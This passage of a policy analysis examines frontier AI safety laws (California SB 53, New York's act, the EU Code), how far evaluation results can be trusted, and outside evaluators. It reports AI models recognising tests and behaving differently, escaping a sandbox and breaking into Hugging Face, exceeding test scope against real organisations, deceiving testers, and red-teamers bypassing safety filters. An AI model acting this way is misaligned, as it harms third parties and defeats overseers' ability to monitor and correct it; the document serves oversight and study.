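- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report
- protecting the weights (the trained parameters) of unreleased models from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- running the company so that it actually does these things
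- managing the risk from in-house use, including the risk that a model gets round its overseers

California's law requires a developer to describe its "approaches" to setting thresholds, but a threshold need not be a number or be low enough to stop any model. Likewise, a company that rarely hires outside testers could probably comply by describing that policy. In its findings, the legislature calls for "standardized, and objective" reporting, but the law's duties include no common format or unit of measurement. Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

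The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the justification, and the change can make the framework weaker. Suppose a company has promised to hold back any model that solves 50% of its practice networks, and expects its next model to solve 55%. It could raise the limit to 60%, explain that network defences have improved, and release the model. On a literal reading of the 30-day rule, it could even publish the new limit after the release. That would be risky, because the company's report on the new model has to summarise the steps it took under the framework, and leaving out the new limit could make that summary misleading.

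### Reports on each model and on in-house use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all of this in a system card, the document that many developers already publish with a new model.

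The statute does not define "substantially modified". The developer explains in its framework how it decides what counts, so it largely controls when a new report is due. A dispute over Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Google's Gemini 3 model, shows why that decision can matter. In February 2026 an updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, more than double the 31.1% of Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, asked Google about these evaluations. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with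 its own documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, but outsiders could not check.

A large developer may submit its summaries of in-house risk on a reasonable schedule other than every three months if it tells the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They do not have to send that text to the state, whereas signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must give theirs to the AI Office.

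### The ban on false statements

SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented or followed their frameworks.

An exception protects a developer's statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so sincere belief is not enough. Suppose a model refuses every request in a single test, and the company then announces that the model cannot help hackers. Its managers may believe this, but a court could find the belief unreasonable. The court would first need someone to explain why refusals are weak evidence of inability, so this part of the law does require some expertise in evaluation.

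### What the law leaves to the developer

SB 53 requires a developer to publish certain information, keep to its framework and tell the truth. It does not prescribe a test, a level of elicitation or a score at which the developer must hold a model back. In the invented practice-network cases, whether the developer complied depends on what it promised. The same model scores 28% with one attempt per network and 61% with ten.

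| What the framework promises | What the company does | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per network; no release at 50% or above | Makes one attempt, reports 28%, releases the model | No breach |
| Ten attempts per network; no release at 50% or above | Makes one attempt, reports that it followed the framework, releases the model | Breach of the framework and probably a false statement |
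| Ten attempts per network; no release at 50% or above | Makes ten attempts, reports 61%, releases the model | Breach of the framework |
| Suitable testing and proportionate safeguards | Makes ten attempts, reports 61%, releases the model | Breach very hard to prove |

In the first three cases, an official could reach an answer from the framework and the company's test logs, without knowing whether one attempt is enough. In the last case, the official would need an expert's view on which safeguards are proportionate to a score of 61%, and the company would find other experts who disagreed with that view.

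The company in the first row tested its model badly and released it when better testing would have shown that it exceeded the company's own limit. SB 53 does not penalize this. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the same test would probably be a breach, because ten attempts cost little and are well known to raise scores.

### What New York adds

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats most of California's scheme almost word for word. The ten topics, the annual review, the 30-day rule, the contents of the transparency report, the grounds for redaction and the ban on false statements are the same in substance.

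New York requires a developer to describe "in detail how" it "handles" each topic, while California asks how the developer "approaches" each one. New York's wording, which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* keeps in the codified version, should make a vague framework harder to defend. "Handles" may also imply that the developer actually uses third parties rather than just having a policy on them, but the act defines neither "in detail" nor "handles". New York also gives developers less freedom over the timing of their summaries of in-house risk, because DIGIT, the state's oversight office, must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

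The biggest addition is a disclosure statement. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current statement on file with DIGIT and has paid its share of the office's costs. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires the statement to give the company's trading names, addresses and three points of contact. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. DIGIT publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

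A company can therefore lose the right to operate in New York for failing to file a statement, but not because its model is dangerous. It can file without evaluating its models, and the act gives DIGIT no power to reject a statement on safety grounds. However, DIGIT decides what further information the statement must contain. It could ask for each model's training compute, to help work out which companies the law covers.

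Section 1429 also lets DIGIT adopt regulations to implement the act and consider extra reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include requiring developers to send their frameworks to the office and to provide more information after a critical incident. DIGIT could probably use this power to make developers disclose how many attempts they allowed per task, or whether they tested a version that does not refuse. Its power to order a particular test or set a pass mark is much more doubtful, because all the examples concern information. SB 53 grants no comparable power. The only regulations it provides for would let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's.

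### What developers have published

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February with a new programming model, gives far more detail than SB 53 requires. For one set of hacking challenges, OpenAI gave the model 16 attempts at each and estimated its chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. For another, it ran only 34 of 40 challenges because of technical problems with the rest, and the model scored 90%. In the most realistic test, the model attacked simulated networks in 15 scenarios and succeeded in 12. One success in 16 attempts counted as a pass, so a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass a scenario about 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶). OpenAI disclosed this rule, which is a sensible way to look for the most a model can do.

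OpenAI also explains that it counts a refusal as a success when deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold, so that refusals cannot hide what the model can do. It reports that GPT-5.3-Codex passed its thresholds on all three hacking tests, but it does not state in the text what score each threshold required, so an outsider can follow how OpenAI measured the model more easily than how it judged the result.

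The card also includes results that a developer might have preferred to leave out. Hired attackers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past a filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers, and found six methods that worked on every example they were required to try. The UK's AI Security Institute developed its own such method in about 10 hours. OpenAI decided that the attackers' findings were no reason to delay the release, since the filter was only one of several safeguards. SB 53 has no rule on whether that decision was right, and required OpenAI only to follow its framework and describe the results truthfully.

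Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the new law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The older policy had committed the company to add specific safeguards, or pause, when a model reached a given level of ability. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as "significantly thinner", with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026 Anthropic also removed the central commitment to pause from the voluntary policy.

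Anthropic cannot face a penalty under SB 53 merely for departing from its voluntary policy, because that policy is not the company's legal framework. However, falsely claiming to follow the policy could still violate the law, as a misleading statement about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it, citing the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework bars OpenAI from releasing a High-risk model until it has put safeguards in place. For cybersecurity, these include protection against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developer or sabotages its work. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released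 the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring the misalignment safeguards only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same view.

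If the critics are right about the wording, the public documents come close to proving a breach without anyone having to test the model. OpenAI classed the model as High. It also conceded in the card that its monitoring of in-house use, which reviews the model's actions only after the fact, would not adequately safeguard against the risks of internal deployment.

If OpenAI is right about the wording, someone must determine whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust evaluation for this and had relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on its experts' judgement. The evidence in the card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the multi-stage hacking scenarios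 that the security company Irregular gave it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out autonomy because an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for working alone.

OpenAI was also more cautious about hacking ability than about autonomy, the two halves of its test. It had no definitive proof that the model's hacking ability was High, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. For autonomy, it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have been required even on its own reading of the test.

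A court would also have to decide whether SB 53's framework duties apply, because they cover only models above its compute threshold and OpenAI gives no compute figure in the card. If OpenAI's "clarification" changed the framework, the company had 30 days to publish the modified version with a justification. The good-faith exception might protect what OpenAI said about its compliance, since the company disclosed its interpretation on the day of the release. But the exception covers only statements, so it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

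The Midas Project found a possible breach by reading OpenAI's published documents, but could not determine from them whether it was a breach. It also relied on OpenAI's candour, because the law requires a summary of the steps a developer took under its framework, and a shorter one might have omitted both the weakness of the monitoring and the doubt about the wording.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public decision on the complaint is known. The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Those models had reportedly operated on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*). Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy.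 The incident weakens OpenAI's defence for the later models if the company still lacked the safeguards, but it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy five months earlier.

The July incident raised a second dispute about wording. OpenAI's framework also has a "Critical" level, at which the company promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Several experts thought the models had reached it. Johnston agreed, but noted that the definition refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer the question at the time. In August it said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold and that it had paused some internal work on it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own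 cybersecurity incidents*). The promise to halt therefore had some effect, but OpenAI decided when it applied.

By then the state was investigating the Hugging Face incident. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced at the end of September that the state had demanded information from OpenAI. The Attorney General sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also mentions deceptive safety claims. The Midas Project had questioned OpenAI's safeguards for in-house use as early as February,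 but the formal investigation the state announced began only after a model had attacked another company.

### Whether the law rewards vagueness

Johnston called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little: a company picks its own safety plan, can change it at any time, and only has to follow it and be honest about it. The obvious way for a company to avoid even this burden is to promise as little as possible. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. These are all more useful for enforcement when a company's promises are precise.

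xAI learned this before the law took effect. In August 2025 it published a framework with a clear limit: it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone could see the problem by comparing two numbers, and nobody could have done so if xAI had promised only to "monitor honesty".

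Anthropic's two documents are better evidence that legal liability itself encourages vagueness, because the same company wrote both and, according to Gallagher, the one with legal force is weaker. But this is only one company, and Gallagher is a critic of the arrangement. Anthropic has presented the voluntary policy as a place for practices that go beyond what regulators require, and a company could have honest reasons for wanting such a document.

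Defenders of the law expect publicity and competition to encourage stronger frameworks. The legislature found that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". A company with an empty framework must still publish it, so customers, journalists and its own staff can compare it with rivals' frameworks. Lawfare points out that SB 53 requires developers that had disclosed less, such as xAI, to adopt practices that others, such as Anthropic, already followed. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has argued that the law's lack of prescription is a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

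OpenAI's behaviour offers some support for this. Its system card went well beyond the legal minimum, and it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could also give OpenAI a "moat", because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for them. Competition can thus lead a large company to favour stricter rules, provided they apply to everyone.

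Publicity seems to have done much less for promises that bind only the company making them than for reports of tests already run. Keeping such a promise could mean giving up a product, which is a greater loss than the embarrassment of reporting a bad result. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports a 2026 Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain danger levels. Fear of SB 53 cannot explain all of this, since Anthropic dropped its pause commitment from a document that the law does not enforce. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gave a commercial reason when he told *TIME* that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

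But precise promises can discourage honest testing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. If a score of 50% would halt a company's main product, everyone involved has a reason to prefer a test that yields 45%. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Still, a framework that lets a company admit to a high score and argue about how to respond might produce more honest testing than one with a strict limit.

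Requiring audits would not solve vagueness, because an auditor can only check a company against what it promised. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework, which Gallagher believes the company designed to be easy to satisfy. The proposed remedy is for an independent expert body to write minimum standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American company accounts. New York could take a smaller step without new legislation. DIGIT could try to use its rulemaking power to define "in detail" so that each developer must state the number of attempts, the tools and the score at which it would hold a model back. Developers would still choose the values, but outsiders would have specific commitments to check them against.

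## How far evaluation results can be trusted

All three laws rely on evaluation results, but a developer can follow its test plan exactly, report the result truthfully and still be wrong about its model. The testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, the model may have detected the test and behaved differently, or the test may have been too easy. Even a sound result does not show how much harm the model would do in the world.

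### Weak elicitation

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues measured how much weak elicitation can lower a score in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025). They gave an AI agent a public set of hacking challenges, then improved it with methods available to an attacker on a small budget, including repeated attempts, better prompts and further training. The equivalent of eight hours on one H100 chip was enough to raise the agent's performance by more than 40% relative to its original level.

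For the invented company with the practice networks, a 40% relative increase would raise the score from 28% to about 39%. If the company keeps a ten-point margin below its 50% threshold, its working limit is 40%, so it would have about one point to spare instead of the 12 it thought it had.

The number of hours testers spend is a poor measure of elicitation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got past the filter on GPT-5.3-Codex in less than a hundredth of the time that OpenAI's hired attackers spent on it. A rule based on testers' hours would not have captured whatever made the institute so much faster.

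To prove a breach of the Code's elicitation standard, an official must know roughly what a better effort would have found. SB 53 allows weak testing, but publication still helps if the developer reports its attempts, its tools and the model version it tested, because a university or a rival can then see what was missing. Without those details, readers of a summary can't tell whether the model lacks a capability or the test was too weak to find it.

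### Models that recognise a test

Extra effort does not help much if the model behaves differently because it has recognised the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from ordinary use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

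*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. Across more than 180 simulated settings, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% after the training. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was probably in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness lowered the rate. The researchers could not rule out that it accounted for part of the drop.

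Those models are now old, but the problem remains. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". Training can produce a similar distortion. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Cotra adds that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

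Alarming results deserve the same suspicion. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies describing misaligned models in human terms need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them.

Test results can also mislead when a model is told that the real systems it is acting on are simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during hacking evaluations. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. A model's behaviour under those instructions is weak evidence of how it would behave if it knew the target was real.

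Article 55 calls for standardised evaluation protocols, but a standardised, reproducible test is probably among the easier ones for a model to recognise, because it is the same every time and its questions may end up in training data. A private test that resembles ordinary work would often be more informative, but other researchers would find it harder to repeat. The Code asks for both realism and reproducibility and leaves the developer to balance them.

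A duty to disclose can still leave readers without information they need. A company could truthfully report a rate of 0.4% without saying how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test, and neither state law requires it to publish that.

### Saturated tests

Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, the test cannot show the upper limit of the model's ability. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, now has this problem. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2026 it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

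The top of that range is about 6.5 times the bottom. If time horizons doubled every four months, the range would span nearly 11 months of progress, so METR could barely use the test to distinguish this model from one released most of a year later. Harder tasks would fix this, but they are expensive to build. To calibrate a single 55-hour task, METR would have to pay at least one expert, and preferably several, for more than a working week.

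Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether a model could take over AI research have also saturated, according to a blogger's reading of the company's August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but the blogger thought it did so with noticeably less conviction than before.

The state-of-the-art standard requires a developer to adopt a harder test once one exists, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will develop one. Until then, a developer may use the best test available and still be unable to show that its model is below a threshold. Disclosure works somewhat better, because a developer can honestly and usefully report a result such as "at least 16 hours, and possibly 55". A summary that shortened this to "16 hours" would present a lower bound as a measured value.

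### From a score to a risk

When a company's tests can no longer settle a question, it has to rely on weaker evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic reported very low catastrophic risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any domain. Its argument was based partly on a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and found the survey too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

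METR's own research had given it reason to distrust such surveys. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers did 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

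METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but by then it also had its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key domain. In a separate review of the risk of sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without major incidents. Such evidence exists only after release, so developers cannot use it to decide whether to release a model. They could at least take it into account later, in the EU's six-monthly updates to Model Reports.

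Even a reliable count of incidents is hard to convert into an estimate of risk. AISI gave another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, a challenge to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent.

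The result is strong evidence that Mythos 5 can overstep its instructions. It is of little use for estimating how often customers would see this happen, since few of them give a model hacking challenges with its safeguards off. To estimate the risk, the developer has to judge how often similar situations arise in ordinary use, how often the safeguards would stop the model, and how bad the remaining cases would be. No test measures all three. A developer can therefore fully meet the EU's evaluation standards and still base its risk estimate mostly on judgement. A duty to disclose would be most useful here, because outsiders could challenge the developer's reasoning without running any tests, but only if the developer publishes enough of it.

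### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic's August report is an unusually good test of that condition. It runs to 186 pages, far more than SB 53 requires, and METR read a fuller internal version. The part METR reviewed in October covers misalignment in high-stakes settings. The risk is that a model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic rated this risk "low" for its models as of 15 July, up from "very low" in the previous report. The rating mainly concerned Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, called Model 2, that Anthropic used only in-house.

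Anthropic's case starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that is, to be able to plan and act against their overseers without leaving evidence that Anthropic would find. Much of the remaining argument depends on this claim. Anthropic has seen misbehaviour that it considers worrying but not catastrophic, and no sign of anything severe and hidden. It treats the lack of such signs as evidence that there is no severe misbehaviour, which is reasonable only if its monitoring would have detected it.

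The better monitoring is at detecting misaligned models, the more a clean record lowers the estimated risk. As a hypothetical example, suppose the estimated chance that a model is severely misaligned is 10% before monitoring, and the monitoring never raises false alarms. If the monitoring would catch 90% of such models and finds nothing, the estimate drops to about 1%. If it would catch only 40% and finds nothing, the estimate drops to about 6%, almost six times as high.

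METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was fairly light. The reviewers say they worked only from the internal version of the report, under terms that predated Anthropic's agreement to give METR wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

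METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training preventing one. That reason weakens as models become more capable. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

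METR judged the report much more harshly on whether the models were misaligned. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR could still agree that the risk was low, because the models might be too limited to do much harm even if they were misaligned. But if the methods would have produced a "low" rating even when the risk was higher, the rating adds little to what METR already believed about the models' limits.

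The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the invented numbers, this is a move from nine in ten towards four in ten. It affects the part of the argument that most of the other claims depend on.

In the public version, Anthropic set out its claims one by one, described its monitoring in an appendix with a section on "important limitations", and warned that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed. A careful reader could have worked out that the conclusion depended heavily on the monitoring, but could not have known that the withheld examples made the monitoring look worse, and would have had no particular reason to suspect it.

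That summer, Anthropic also discovered a gap in an earlier search. It had scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of the four incidents in which its models broke into real systems, but the scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. Anthropic noticed them in August only while assembling material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. This was a search of old records rather than the routine monitoring that METR criticised, but in both cases the reliability of a finding of no incidents depends on the quality of the search.

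The August report's section on automated research had a similar gap between its two versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A doubling matters because Anthropic's policy uses it as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

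A prosecutor would struggle to show that Anthropic's public sentence was false under SB 53, because the company's best estimate was below two. But a reader who saw only that sentence would have thought the threshold was further off than Anthropic did. METR could publish its verdict, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets, so the public could be missing similar evidence even when a developer fully complies. The EU's AI Office should in principle see more, because a Model Report must include all the evaluation results relevant to the risks, but it would still need someone who could see in the raw examples what METR saw.

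### A test result that stopped a release

Evaluations can still change what a company does. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. The model was meant to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) and "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for instructions.

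OpenAI gave up a flagship product weeks before its launch, while rivals were constantly releasing new models. This is good evidence that internal tests can affect a company's decisions. But OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful that autumn, because its models had recently broken into Hugging Face and California was investigating. The case therefore does not show what the company would have done without those pressures.

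The decision also relied on the most trustworthy kind of result. A model that deceives its testers has shown that it will deceive people in at least some circumstances, but one that behaves well may be honest or may have recognised the test. Hacking scores are similarly one-sided, because they show only the minimum a model can do. Evaluations are therefore better grounds for holding a model back than for declaring it safe, but developers mostly need them to show that a model is safe.

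Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to publish the results, because OpenAI never deployed the model. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it.

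## Outside evaluators and auditors

Regulators can rely on outside experts without employing them, as with the three people who wrote METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report. External evaluators test models, and auditors check whether companies have kept to their safety frameworks. Someone, usually the regulator, must also check that the evaluators and auditors are competent and independent.

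Auditing and external evaluation call for different skills. Suppose the company with the fifty practice networks has promised to make ten attempts per network and not to release the model if it scores 50% or above. It reports a score of 45% and releases the model. An auditor finds ten attempts for every network and a result of 45% in the test logs, and reports that the company kept its promise. An external evaluator runs the model again with better tools and gets 58%. Both findings are correct, but the auditor needed complete records and a basic grasp of how the test works, while the evaluator had to be at least as good at elicitation as the company's own staff. An official who wants to rely on them must find out whether the auditor owns shares in the company and whether the evaluator's tools made for a fair test.

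### What evaluators get to see

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must bring in external evaluators, unless one of the two exemptions applies, and give them "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says the Code does not specify what that means in practice. Evaluators have often had days rather than weeks to test a model. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, far short of the Code's 20 business days.

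Access covers what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which differ mainly in the first two.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send queries and read the outputs | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk | Best practice |
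| AL2 | Grey-box: a limited view of the model's internals | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to the internals, and the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result | More innovative methods |

The last column is the researchers' interpretation of the Code, and they think the standards may change. If they are right about AL2, a developer that gives outsiders only a chat window and a short briefing does not meet the state of the art, at least for a model much more capable than its predecessor.

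Black-box access can include a version of the model that does not refuse, but it shows evaluators only the answers the model happens to give. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer one time in 1,000, an evaluator who asks 100 times will probably miss it, since the chance of 100 harmless answers is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. An evaluator with grey-box access can read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, and would see the 0.1% after a single query. White-box access also lets evaluators train the model further themselves, so they do not have to rely on the developer's claim that its elicitation was thorough.

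Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Outsiders can use a model's output probabilities to work out its size and architecture, which are trade secrets. An evaluator who can train the model and study its filters learns ways around them that criminals could use, and one who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with controlled interfaces, accounts that expire and reading rooms on company premises, all of which other industries use. Giving evaluators more time is harder, because longer evaluations can delay a release.

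### Evaluators inside the company

Even an evaluator with white-box access may see only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also cause damage inside the company, such as by corrupting the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the company as much as on the model, including whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo has an interest in the paper's conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published it. But the Hugging Face case supports the conclusion, because OpenAI was still testing those models when they broke out.

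The proposed remedy is embedded evaluation, which the European Commission defines as giving qualified outsiders employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. No law requires it yet, but two companies began trying it in autumn 2026.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require narrow redactions. The company also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm. It gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

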